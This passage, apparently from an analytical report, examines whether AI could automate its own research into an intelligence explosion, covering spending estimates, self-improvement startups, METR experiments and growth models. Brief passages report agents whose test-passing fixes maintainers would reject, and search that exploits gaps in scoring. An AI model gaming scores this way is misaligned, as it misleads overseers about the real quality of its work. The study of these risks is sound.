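This last use is the most direct evidence for the first premise. In July 2026, OpenAI said that the share of its research compute going to AI coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months, which means it doubled about every 27 days on average. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%, but OpenAI's statement doesn't include the final figure. The share could have risen from 0.01% to 1%, leaving almost all the research compute for other things, or from 0.5% to 50%, in which case the assistants would use as much as all the experiments and training runs combined.

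Even a precise share would leave some doubt about what the money achieves, because a coding assistant might be writing a new training algorithm or fixing the formatting of a chart. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask AI companies to publish how they divide their research spending between staff, data, experiments and inference, and what share of their technical advances AI produces. They count both among the biggest unknowns in the study of self-improving AI, and think companies could feasibly share the figures.

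### From total spending to one developer's research

"Large sums now pay for the automation of AI research" could mean that people spend large sums for that purpose, or that they spend them on resources that automated research would use, whatever their reason for buying them. For example, a company that buys chips to run a chatbot doesn't intend to start an intelligence explosion, but it could still use the chips for one.

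The second meaning is easier to quantify. The estimate below starts with the four companies' plans for 2026 and removes whatever seems unlikely to contribute to a self-improvement loop. Each percentage is an assumption about how much of the previous line remains, and some are much better supported than others.

| Step | Share kept | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned capital spending, 2026 | – | $720 billion | $740 billion |
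| Chips and servers, without buildings and other long-lived assets | 60–75% | $432 billion | $555 billion |
| Hardware for AI, without ordinary cloud computing | 60–90% | $259 billion | $500 billion |
| Hardware that frontier developers use to develop and run their models | 30–60% | $78 billion | $300 billion |
| Research, without serving customers | 40–60% | $31 billion | $180 billion |
| Experiments and other research, without final training runs | 77–90% | $24 billion | $162 billion |
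| The part belonging to one leading developer | 20–35% | $5 billion | $57 billion |

Microsoft said about 75% of its third-quarter capital spending went on short-lived assets, mainly processors, according to 陆. The estimate uses that share as the upper limit for spending on chips and servers, because the other companies may spend relatively more on buildings and Amazon's total includes its robots and satellites.

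*Hardware for AI.* Many of the processors run ordinary websites and databases. Amazon says its yearly purchases of property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion mainly because of AI, but it doesn't give AI's share of the total. The 60–90% range is a judgement.

*Use by frontier developers.* This is the weakest step. Google and Meta are frontier developers, but they also use AI hardware to run their search, advertising and social-media businesses. Amazon and Microsoft rent theirs to OpenAI and Anthropic, which are very large customers, but also to thousands of others. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that the company installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds, which would be about 2.3 million a year, and that customers take them up almost as fast, but he didn't say what customers use them for.

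Epoch AI estimates that research used about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 and about 60% of Anthropic's. The lower limit for research's share is set at 40% because customers may have taken a larger share since then.

*Final training runs.* The 77% comes from the estimate for MiniMax, a Chinese company, and the 90% from the estimate for OpenAI in an earlier year. They may not apply to the leading developers in 2026.

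If three to five developers had most of the research hardware, each would have 20% to 35% of it on average.

The result is between 3% and 22% of the original total for all frontier developers together, and between about 1% and 8% for one of them. The low and high columns apply only if every guess errs in the same direction, which is unlikely. Taking the middle of each range leaves about $69 billion for all the developers and $19 billion for one.

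These are purchase prices of hardware that will last for years. If the chips work for five years, $19 billion of hardware costs a little under $4 billion a year, before electricity. That is close to Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of Anthropic's research compute in 2025, so the $19 billion estimate is probably not wildly wrong. It leaves out the chips that developers bought or rented in earlier years and still have, and the data centres they use that belong to other companies, such as Oracle.

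Developers could also quickly shift compute between research and serving customers. Meta says its current and planned capacity gives it "flexibility to allocate resources across model training", its core business and new products. On the middle assumptions, a developer that stopped serving customers and used all its compute for research would roughly double its research hardware. It would also lose its revenue, so it would probably do this only if it expected to gain something worth more.

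People still direct many of the experiments that this money pays for, and the estimate doesn't show that AI does the research. But a developer that got AI to do the research could begin without first raising money for new facilities. In this sense the first premise is very likely true, because even by the lowest estimate, one developer has $5 billion of suitable hardware from a single year's purchases.

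### Companies founded to automate AI research

A few new companies raise money specifically for this purpose, so their intentions are clearer. The three best documented raised just over $2 billion in total.

Recursive, also known as Recursive Superintelligence, calls self-improving AI the "fastest path to superintelligence". It wants to automate the whole scientific method, first in AI research and then in other sciences. Richard Socher, formerly of Salesforce, and Tim Rocktäschel, formerly of Google DeepMind, lead the company, along with researchers from OpenAI, Meta and Uber AI. The company had published no concrete technical results when it announced its funding, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*.

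Mirendil, founded by Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta, instead plans to build AI that designs experiments, searches for good settings, evaluates the resulting models and runs the next round of training (Dina, 2026, *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI*). It would then sell this AI to other organisations. A university biology laboratory, for example, could use it to build a model for finding drug targets without employing a machine-learning team. Neyshabur and Mehta left Anthropic in December 2025 after about a year there, and the company had no product when it announced its funding in June 2026.

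Discovery Loop is the newest and has raised the most. Jeff Dean, who long led AI research at Google, founded it with three others in August 2026 to build AI for problems in machine learning, science and engineering. On 2 December, Dean (2026) announced in *Our Seed Round* that it had raised $1.2 billion and had 43 people, or about $28 million per person. Its investors include Alphabet and more than 200 individuals, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two pioneers of the neural networks behind today's AI.

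| Company | Raised | Valuation | Main backers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive | $650 million | $4.65 billion | GV (Google Ventures), Greycroft; also Nvidia and AMD Ventures |
| Mirendil | $200 million | $1 billion | Andreessen Horowitz, Kleiner Perkins; also Nvidia |
| Discovery Loop | $1.2 billion | Not in its announcement | Radical Ventures, Khosla Ventures; also Alphabet, Lightspeed, Kleiner Perkins and Doerr Capital |

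Discovery Loop is also the only one of the three to report results with its funding. Dean says that its AI agents have run over 5,000 "automated improvement loops" on its models and infrastructure, and that productivity per person is at least ten times what its staff have seen elsewhere. These claims are hard to assess. The announcement doesn't define a loop or report how many loops improved anything, or by how much. That many successful changes to a training algorithm would be extraordinary, but the loops could also be routine attempts to tune some setting. The productivity figure depends on "various metrics" that Dean doesn't name. A small, very experienced team with a lot of money might also be unusually productive without self-improving AI.

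These companies closely resemble Hanson's imaginary start-up UberTool, and investors have put in hundreds of times the millions of dollars he imagined. This shows that they take the idea seriously, but it isn't much evidence that the idea works. An investor who sees a 5% chance of a 100-fold return can reasonably invest while thinking the company will probably fail. One important difference is that Mirendil plans to sell its tools to others, while UberTool keeps its tools to itself.

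The three companies' budgets are small next to those of frontier developers. The $2.05 billion they raised is less than the four big companies together spend on capital in a single day. It would cover Alphabet's loss on central AI research and other shared costs for about 25 days. If Discovery Loop makes its $1.2 billion last two to three years, it can spend $400 million to $600 million a year on everything, including salaries. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research compute alone in 2025.

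A small company can still matter if it finds a better method, and Dean says that Discovery Loop already runs experiments on a scale comparable to much larger organisations. But a small company that wanted to start an intelligence explosion on its own hardware would have far less hardware than OpenAI or Google. Most of the resources for automated AI research are in companies that do many other things and never had to raise money specifically for it.

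### Whether the spending can last

The most obvious threat to this investment is that investors lose patience. Several of the companies no longer cover their capital spending with cash from their operations. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left from its operations after capital spending, was minus $42.4 billion over the 12 months to September 2026, compared with $14.8 billion over the previous 12 months. Alphabet's was minus $9.07 billion in the third quarter, only its second negative quarter since going public, and its shares fell by more than 10% in late trading. Meta's was minus $2.1 billion. Among the four, only Microsoft reported positive free cash flow for its latest period, at $18.6 billion.

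Borrowing fills much of the gap. According to LaC News24, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. Bank of America's forecast for 2027 implies that the largest cloud companies would together spend about $163 billion more than their operations bring in. Meta is creating a new class of shares that would let it raise money without reducing Mark Zuckerberg's control, and is moving investment from virtual reality mainly to AI. According to CNA, Oracle expects its capital spending to peak in this fiscal year and the next, and has promised to raise no more than $20 billion of further financing for AI through its 2030 fiscal year.

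The companies defend this spending by saying that customers want more computing power than they can supply. Sales at Amazon's cloud business grew 39.3% in the third quarter, the fastest rate in almost five years, and Google's cloud revenue more than doubled. Jassy expects Amazon's cloud sales to grow by over 40% in both 2027 and 2028. He may be right, but some of the demand comes from AI developers that themselves rely on investors. If those investors pulled out, the cloud companies could lose customers and find it harder to borrow at the same time.

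A collapse in funding would hurt the start-ups first, since they have little or no revenue. Frontier developers might move compute from research to paying customers to survive. If customers left and chips stood idle, developers might instead use those chips for research. Either way, the data centres built in 2025 and 2026 would still exist. Less spending would slow the growth of hardware, but a software intelligence explosion, by definition, doesn't need that growth.

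## Software that could do AI research by itself

A developer with billions of dollars' worth of chips still needs people or software to choose the experiments, write the code and interpret the results. The second premise is that AI can do a growing share of this work. Good coding assistants alone don't prove this, since Engelbart's tools also sped up part of a skilled job without making the whole job much faster.

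Most systems built for this purpose repeat the same four steps. They change a program, run the new version, score it, and keep the change if the score improves. The systems differ in what they change and in how much a person has to decide beforehand.

### Evolutionary program search

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, uses an evolutionary process to find better algorithms. A person writes a working program for some problem and a second program that scores any solution. A Gemini language model then reads some of the best solutions so far and suggests edits. AlphaEvolve runs each edited version, scores it, and adds the good ones to the pool that supplies the model's next examples.

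*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) collects results from several systems like this. Google reported that AlphaEvolve made a key kernel, a low-level routine used in training Gemini, 23% faster. Google also reported that AlphaEvolve's better method for scheduling computing jobs recovered 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing power.

The kernel is a real example of an AI speeding up the training of its successors, but it shortens the whole training run by much less than 23%. If the routine took up, say, 5% of the run, the run would be about 1% shorter.

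TTT-Discover, from January 2026, continues to train the language model while it works on a problem, so the model gets better at that problem. It wrote a version of TriMul, a routine in the protein-structure program AlphaFold, that ran over 15% faster than the best human versions. The engineers who had set the task said its strategy was similar to that of the best humans, "but executed better".

People still choose the problem, write the scoring program and decide whether to use the highest-scoring result. The scoring program needs particular care, because the search will exploit anything the score doesn't measure.

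### Agents that rewrite their own code

An AI agent is a language model with an ordinary program around it. The program gives the model instructions, lets it open files and run commands, and controls when it tries again. The Darwin Gödel Machine improves this program by having the agent edit it.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a branching archive of coding agents. An agent from the archive modifies its own code, and the system tests the new version on two sets of programming problems, SWE-bench and Polyglot. The scores determine whether the new version stays in the archive. Because the archive branches, the search can continue from other versions if one is unpromising.

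This is closer to Good's machine that designs a better machine, but people still choose the tests, and some parts of the search procedure never change. Rewriting the program around a model also doesn't retrain the model, and most of an agent's ability comes from the model.

In SWE-bench, agents try to fix reported problems in real software, and automatic tests check the fixes. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, studied recent agents' fixes that had passed these tests. According to METR's *Notes*, the software's maintainers would have refused to merge about half of them. A system that selects agents by these scores could therefore produce agents whose scores improve more than their code does.

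The company Weco has applied a similar idea to research itself. Its system, AIDE2, improves the tools and instructions of an automated experiment loop. It tests each change on separate benchmarks, so a change can't easily succeed just by fitting one of them.

### Agents that run training experiments

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, released autoresearch, which gives an AI agent one chip and the training code for a small language model. The agent edits the code, trains the model for about five minutes, and measures how well it predicts text. If the result is better, the agent keeps the edit and starts again from there. Karpathy supplied only the code, the instructions and the measure of success.

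Over about two days, the agent tried around 700 changes and kept around 20. Together these cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%. Karpathy had worked on this code himself without finding them. Many were small adjustments to constants. Some only changed the random seed, an arbitrary number that sets a program's random choices, so part of the gain may have been luck. Karpathy said the work wasn't ground-breaking research yet.

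The NanoGPT speedrun is a harder test because many people have already worked on the problem. It is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 successive records. AI agents had set four recent records by then, according to an April note from METR (2026).

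In July, METR (2026) published an experiment in which six models tried to improve record 78, of 85.56 seconds. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days and had 32 chips for running experiments in parallel. The best change that Claude Opus 4.8 found went through the following cycle:

1. The existing method schedules 1,450 training steps in three equal stages. The last stage trains the model on longer passages of text.
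2. The agent cuts the schedule to 1,390 steps and gives the last stage 38% of them instead of a third.
3. It trains the model with the new schedule, which takes about a minute and a half. Timings vary by chance, so METR's instructions are to confirm promising changes with eight runs. The agent can do four at once, so this takes roughly three minutes of training.
4. The model reaches the target accuracy about 60 steps earlier, which saves 0.6–0.8% of the time, or a little over half a second.
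5. The agent keeps the change and looks for the next one.
6. After the experiment, METR reruns the agent's solutions more than 40 times each to rule out luck. The speedrun's maintainer reviews this change and judges it good enough to merge.

METR estimates that a 1% improvement costs about $2,500 in human labour, so finding this one would have taken $1,500 to $2,000 of a person's time.

Most cycles produced no improvement. GPT-5.5 created about 650 variants, mostly combinations of the same few settings, and ended up about 1% faster than the record. Opus 4.8 ended up about 1.5% faster. Two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements.

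Some of the real speedups were of little use either. One change stopped training as soon as the model reached the target, and another froze part of the network just before that point. The maintainer rejected both as too brittle. He or she estimated that only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's was worth merging, and described most of the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

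#### The expenditure horizon

METR uses these results to calculate an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a human would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the human only on smaller budgets. Interviews with two leading contributors and an AI's estimates of how long each record took suggested that each 1% improvement required about 16 hours of work. At $150 an hour, that is roughly $2,500.

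The horizon was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. Spending the full $10,000 on human labour would have produced an improvement of about 4%, well over twice what either agent achieved. METR concluded that autonomous agents had so far made a minimal difference to the speedrun, which had taken people an estimated 1,650 hours.

These numbers are very rough. If a 1% improvement really costs $1,000 of human labour, the horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. Experiments made up 70–90% of most agents' costs, and METR thinks its set-up wasted many of those experiments. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that the study leaves out newer models, including Opus 5, which Anthropic says wastes less effort on dead ends.

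### Why agents take the easy gains first

Cunningham and Shetty, who both work at METR, offer a simple model of why a company can't keep getting improvements just by rerunning an agent, even if the agent can produce a 1% improvement for less than a person can. They compare the agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but can only reach the lower part of the tree.

Suppose there are 100 possible improvements to some program, all equally valuable, and the agent can find only 30 of them. For each $1,000 spent, the agent finds half of what remains within its reach, while people find 5% of everything that remains. With $1,000 each, the agent finds 15 improvements and the people find five. With $5,000 each, the agent finds 29 and the people about 23. The people overtake the agent at just under $7,000, when each has found about 30. With a second $5,000, the agent would find less than one more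 improvement than it did with the first.

In general, if λ is the share of improvements within the agent's reach, H and A are spending on humans and agents, and h and a are the rates at which each finds improvements, then

share left to find = λ × e^(−hH − aA) + (1 − λ) × e^(−hH)

Spending more on agents shrinks only the first term. In the example, a company with a large budget should spend about $2,400 on the agent, then switch to people. A better model has a longer reach, so progress can jump with each new generation and then slow again.

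Cunningham and Shetty read the evidence "very loosely" and estimate that, as of March 2026, agents could get about as far on well-studied problems as a professional could in a week, though elsewhere they say about a month. The model fits the results on NanoGPT, where older agents soon stopped making progress and newer ones got further. But it leaves out the help AI gives human researchers. It also assumes that human discoveries never open up new easy gains, though some do.

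Muon, a training algorithm that people invented for the speedrun, cut the time by 21% in October 2024, while two early patches by AI systems gained about 1.2% and 0.9%. The gap is partly due to timing, because Muon arrived when training still took half an hour and there were many more improvements left to find. The six later human records that METR asked about gained 1.6% each on average, so a good agent run now gains about as much as an ordinary human record. The more important difference is usefulness outside the speedrun. Developers have used Muon to train models with up to a trillion parameters, whereas the maintainer thought that most of the agents' changes would be less useful for other models.

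### Automated researchers inside frontier developers

The developers' own agents may do better than any that outsiders can test, since they can work with private research code and unreleased models. The companies publish some of their own measures of this, but outsiders can't check most of the underlying records.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates the company's AI research on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. It collaborated or led in more than 90%. None of the work reached AL5, where AI would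 also have to identify the problem and deploy the solution.

"Leads" is a generous word, because a person still decides what to ask for. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. Even if the ratings are accurate, a quarter of the work may not produce a quarter of the progress.

Another Anthropic study suggests that people's attention now limits how much the agents do. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that by August, agents directed by individual employees were working six times as many hours as the employees. But agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. If AI could provide that input, the same sessions could in principle produce up to five times as much.

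Anthropic also has Claude speed up training code. Claude made the code run 52 times as fast, compared with four times for skilled humans, according to BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*. The difference in starting points helps explain why the gain on NanoGPT was only 1.5%, since people had already spent two years removing waste from that code. In another benchmark that Cunningham and Shetty describe, an agent achieved a 142-fold speedup largely by replacing slow Python code with calls to a standard library. A large speedup may therefore reflect the agent's skill or the slowness of the original program.

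In a September post on its efforts to automate research, OpenAI claimed to have reached its goal of an "automated research intern", according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. OpenAI defines this as a system that can complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people directing it and setting the priorities. A person still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

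In July, OpenAI had also said that GPT-5.6 Sol helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI didn't mention this in the 81-page document it published about GPT-5.6 Sol.

#### An outside look at Anthropic

The closest thing to an independent check came in November 2026, after Anthropic let METR examine internal data and interview staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to using AI in research and development, though it was very unsure of this figure.

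This is good evidence that AI does a useful share of the research, but the researchers still used it mainly as an assistant. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

Readers can't verify much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it was commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. METR also warned that its index may overstate how much the models have improved, because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

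### What happens with an open question

The methods above mostly start with a clear target. Kirgis and colleagues tested what happens without one. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect a change in the character of the data fed to a certain kind of model that works on tables.

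Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and further credit for chips. The answers hadn't been published, so the agent couldn't look them up. The papers' original authors then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

The agents did almost all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired computing environments that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The researchers had to fix one bug in the agent software. The agents' success surprised most of the colleagues who had made predictions, since nine of the eleven had expected errors that the agents couldn't resolve.

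But the papers were bad. On a scale from one to six, the original authors gave one paper a two and the other a one, both clear rejections. The agents' first ideas were much like the authors' own. The agents tried the most ambitious idea first, on small or artificial data, and dropped it when the test failed. They repeated this until they were down to their weakest idea. The agent working on the personas question had set aside 42 hours to explore but committed to an idea after five. The agent working on the other question tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would, which one of the original authors called "a huge leap".

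The agents also got criticism from AI reviewers. Their main reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it identified many of the flaws that the authors later criticized. However, it listed the serious flaws alongside many trivial ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. This seems unlikely to explain such low scores. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways when the researchers gave it one of the questions with different agent software.

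AI-written papers have done better in blind review. One of three papers by the AI Scientist-v2 system scored above the acceptance threshold of a 2025 workshop. But acceptance at conferences depends partly on chance. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the successes.

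### Why cheap scoring matters so much

| Research task | Who does it now | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | People | The definitions that Anthropic and OpenAI use |
| Reviewing the literature and suggesting first ideas | AI, fairly well | Kirgis and colleagues |
| Writing code and running experiments | AI, with some supervision | Kirgis and colleagues; Anthropic's index |
| Improving a program that has a quick, reliable score | AI, sometimes beyond the best human result | AlphaEvolve, TTT-Discover, autoresearch |
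| Finding methods that work across many models | Mostly people | Muon, compared with the agents' changes to NanoGPT |
| Judging the evidence and knowing when to start over | People | Kirgis and colleagues |

AI is good at reproducing published results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which a model gets a paper's code and data and must confirm the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had mastered the benchmark fifteen months later.

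AI does best where a computer can quickly and cheaply check whether an attempt succeeded, partly because it may need many attempts for each success. Karpathy's agent kept about one change in 35. At five minutes per attempt, one chip can run 35 attempts in about three hours. If each attempt needed a $1 million training run, a single success would cost $35 million, and it would make sense to pay for an expert who wastes fewer attempts. METR notes that developers may have to spend millions of dollars to find out how well a new training method works on a frontier model. They can test ideas on small models first, but somebody has to judge which results will carry over to larger ones.

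Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to help more with tasks such as running finished models efficiently than with designing new architectures. This could cause growth to speed up and then stall once the parts AI doesn't improve make up most of the cost. If two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, training as a whole becomes only about 1.8 times as efficient.

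Developers can also use a reliable score to train a model, by rewarding it for each success, so abilities that a computer can check tend to improve quickly. If AI reviewers could reliably tell good research from bad, developers could train models on their verdicts in the same way, and research judgement might improve quickly too. The reviewers that Kirgis and colleagues used rejected both bad papers, but they might have rejected good ones as well.

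It remains unclear how much of AI progress needs that kind of judgement. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier development is open-ended research and how much consists of raising a known score. Genewein and colleagues think that past gains in algorithmic efficiency came largely from many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs. Hanson made a similar claim about innovation in general to argue against the idea of a runaway leader, but it makes the second premise easier to satisfy. If most progress comes from small improvements, and many of those take few resources to test, then AI can take over a large share of the research before it can choose a good question or recognise a dead end. On this evidence the second premise is probably true, although no system yet does AI research by itself.

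## Whether the process could sustain itself on fixed hardware

Even if AI did all of a developer's research, progress on a fixed stock of chips would keep speeding up only if efficiency gains let those chips run more AI researchers, and their number grew faster than new ideas became harder to find.

### The condition for acceleration

Most recent models of this process adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in general. Ord sets out a simple version, which has four parts:

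1. *Research raises efficiency.* Let *A* be the efficiency of the AI software and *L* the number of researchers improving it.
2. *Ideas get harder to find.* Each time *A* doubles, the same team needs 2^β times as long to double it again. If β is 0.5, that is 1.41 times as long.
3. *Parallel work is partly wasted.* Researchers duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate, so twice as many of them work only 2^λ times as fast. If λ is 0.6, that is 1.52 times as fast.
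4. *Efficiency multiplies the researchers.* When *A* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* doubles too.

With *C* for the fixed stock of compute and δ for a constant, this gives

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β), where L = C × A

and therefore

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

Only *A* changes on the right-hand side. If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as *A* rises, and each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before.

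The ratio λ/β is the returns to research. If research effort doubles, efficiency can double λ/β times before the extra difficulty cancels the extra effort. Because each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, progress accelerates if the ratio is greater than one.

The table follows two cases in which λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes 100 days.

| Doubling | Days if β = 0.5 (returns of 1.2) | Days if β = 0.7 (returns of 0.86) |
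|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100 | 100 |
| 2nd | 93 | 107 |
| 3rd | 87 | 115 |
| 4th | 81 | 123 |
| 5th | 76 | 132 |
| 10th | 54 | 187 |
| First ten together | 747 | 1,393 |

In the first case, doublings of efficiency get shorter so steadily that infinitely many would fit into about four years, while in the second each doubling takes longer than the last. The two cases are hard to tell apart early on, since after one year efficiency has risen about 16-fold in the first and about tenfold in the second. Even in the second case, efficiency improves a thousandfold in under four years.

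In the equation, thinking is the only input to research. Researchers also need chips for experiments, and that need could slow progress considerably in both cases.

Papers on this subject define *r* differently. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use it for λ/β in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), while Ord uses it for 1 + λ − β. In the first case above, *r* would be 1.2 by Eth and Davidson's definition and 1.1 by Ord's. In the second, it would be 0.86 and 0.9. The critical value is one under both definitions, so a reader can easily confuse them without noticing.

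### If AI did all the research

Nobody can observe fully automated research yet, so Eth and Davidson estimate the returns from research by people. They estimate how many times efficiency in a field doubled for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Epoch AI had calculated this ratio for several fields, measuring effort by the number of researchers. Its central estimates were 1.4 for image recognition, 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing systems use data, and 3.5 for programs that solve a certain kind of logic puzzle.

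*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists some later estimates, including 1.89 for language models, with a range from 1.07 to 3.21. Most of these estimates are above one, but the ranges are wide. The range for image recognition is 0.8 to 2.4. Counting researchers also leaves out the yearly growth in their computing power. If some of their progress came from the added computing power, the returns on fixed hardware would be lower.

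Eth and Davidson think AI software currently doubles in efficiency about every six months, and that full automation might cut this to a month or two. If the first doubling took one month and returns were 0.7, the next four doublings would take about 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Efficiency would still rise roughly 30-fold in under a year, which they guess is similar to the current pace of progress from hardware and software combined. If returns were three, the next four doublings would take about 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

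Davidson and Thomas Houlden then simulated how far an explosion might go in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They imagine that a developer replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much thinking. They expect software progress to speed up only about eightfold at first, with a range from 2 to 32, partly because the AI systems would share the same chips for experiments. Later progress depends on the returns, for which their middle estimate is 1.2, and on how far the software can improve before it reaches its limit, which they put between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude away.

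They conclude that there is about a 60% chance that the explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. These are years of progress at the recent pace, to which hardware and software contributed about equally, so three years of progress from software alone would take six years' worth of software improvements. (They also put the chance that returns start above one at about 60%, which is a different claim.)

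In their middle case, the self-sustaining part of the explosion is surprisingly modest. They assume that returns fall by the same amount with every doubling and reach zero at the limit. If returns start at 1.2 and the limit is ten orders of magnitude away, or about 33 doublings, returns fall below one after the sixth doubling. By then progress is at most about 50% faster than it was just after automation, a much smaller gain than the initial eightfold jump.

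All these estimates assume that AI has already automated the research, and Davidson and Houlden admit that guesswork heavily influenced them. Forecasters who didn't assume full automation were more cautious. In August 2025, METR published a survey on whether effective compute, which combines computing power with efficiency, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Cunningham and colleagues report that the median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) gave it 8%.

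### Why growth would stay finite

In the equation, better software immediately helps to produce still better software, but in practice each new AI system takes time to build. Ord calls this the generation time and proves that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero.

If each generation takes at least a month, at most 12 fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, so the total added in a year is finite, however large each amount is.

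The generation time also has to shrink quickly enough. If the *n*th generation takes 12/*n* months (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on), infinitely many generations take infinitely long. But if each generation takes half as long as the last (12, 6, 3, 1.5 and so on), infinitely many fit into two years. Even a fixed gain from each generation would then be enough for infinite growth within that time.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can rewrite the program around a model in seconds, but improving the first and largest stage of training takes months. He finds it plausible that progress would accelerate as machines took over from people, then grow exponentially at a very fast rate once the generation time stopped falling, and finally level off.

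This is a good reason to reject the literal prediction of infinity after four years, but it doesn't make the process safe. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and never accelerated it further, each year would still bring a decade of progress.

His result also limits what measurements can show. Suppose a developer's AI improves by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If this pattern continued, the AI would never become infinitely capable in a finite time, even though the pattern looks like the start of an explosion. Returns measured over a few years are only evidence about later returns, which could rise or fall outside the measured range.

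### What today's AI adds to research

The returns to research are not the only thing that matters while people still do much of the work. Developers also need to know how much a better model helps. Cunningham and colleagues try to work this out with the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's single score for a model's general ability, which combines many benchmarks. The calculation goes as follows:

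1. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the number of researchers and the amount of compute for experiments. This implies returns of one, so research effort has to double with each doubling of efficiency just to keep the pace steady.
2. Doubling the training compute has raised a model's score by about 4.5 points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same.
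3. For progress to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must therefore double the amount of research that gets done. That works out at about 15% more for each point.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers more productive. In a survey Anthropic published in April 2026, its staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of 15%. At 9%, doubling efficiency produces only about 1.5 times as much research, but the next doubling requires twice as much.

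The fourfold figure is probably far too high, because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a 2026 METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. If those were the gains over the same 16 points, each point would add only 2% to 4%. In an earlier METR experiment, experienced programmers were slower with AI. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more research. Even a real gain in staff productivity would produce a smaller gain in research, since research also depends on chips.

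But the average may not reflect a recent increase. Suppose the first eight points made no difference and the last eight made researchers four times as productive. Each of those last points would then have raised productivity by about 19%, which is over the threshold. If the last eight only doubled productivity, each would have raised it by about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the value of a point is probably rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration isn't happening yet but could begin soon.

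#### Narrow and broad ability

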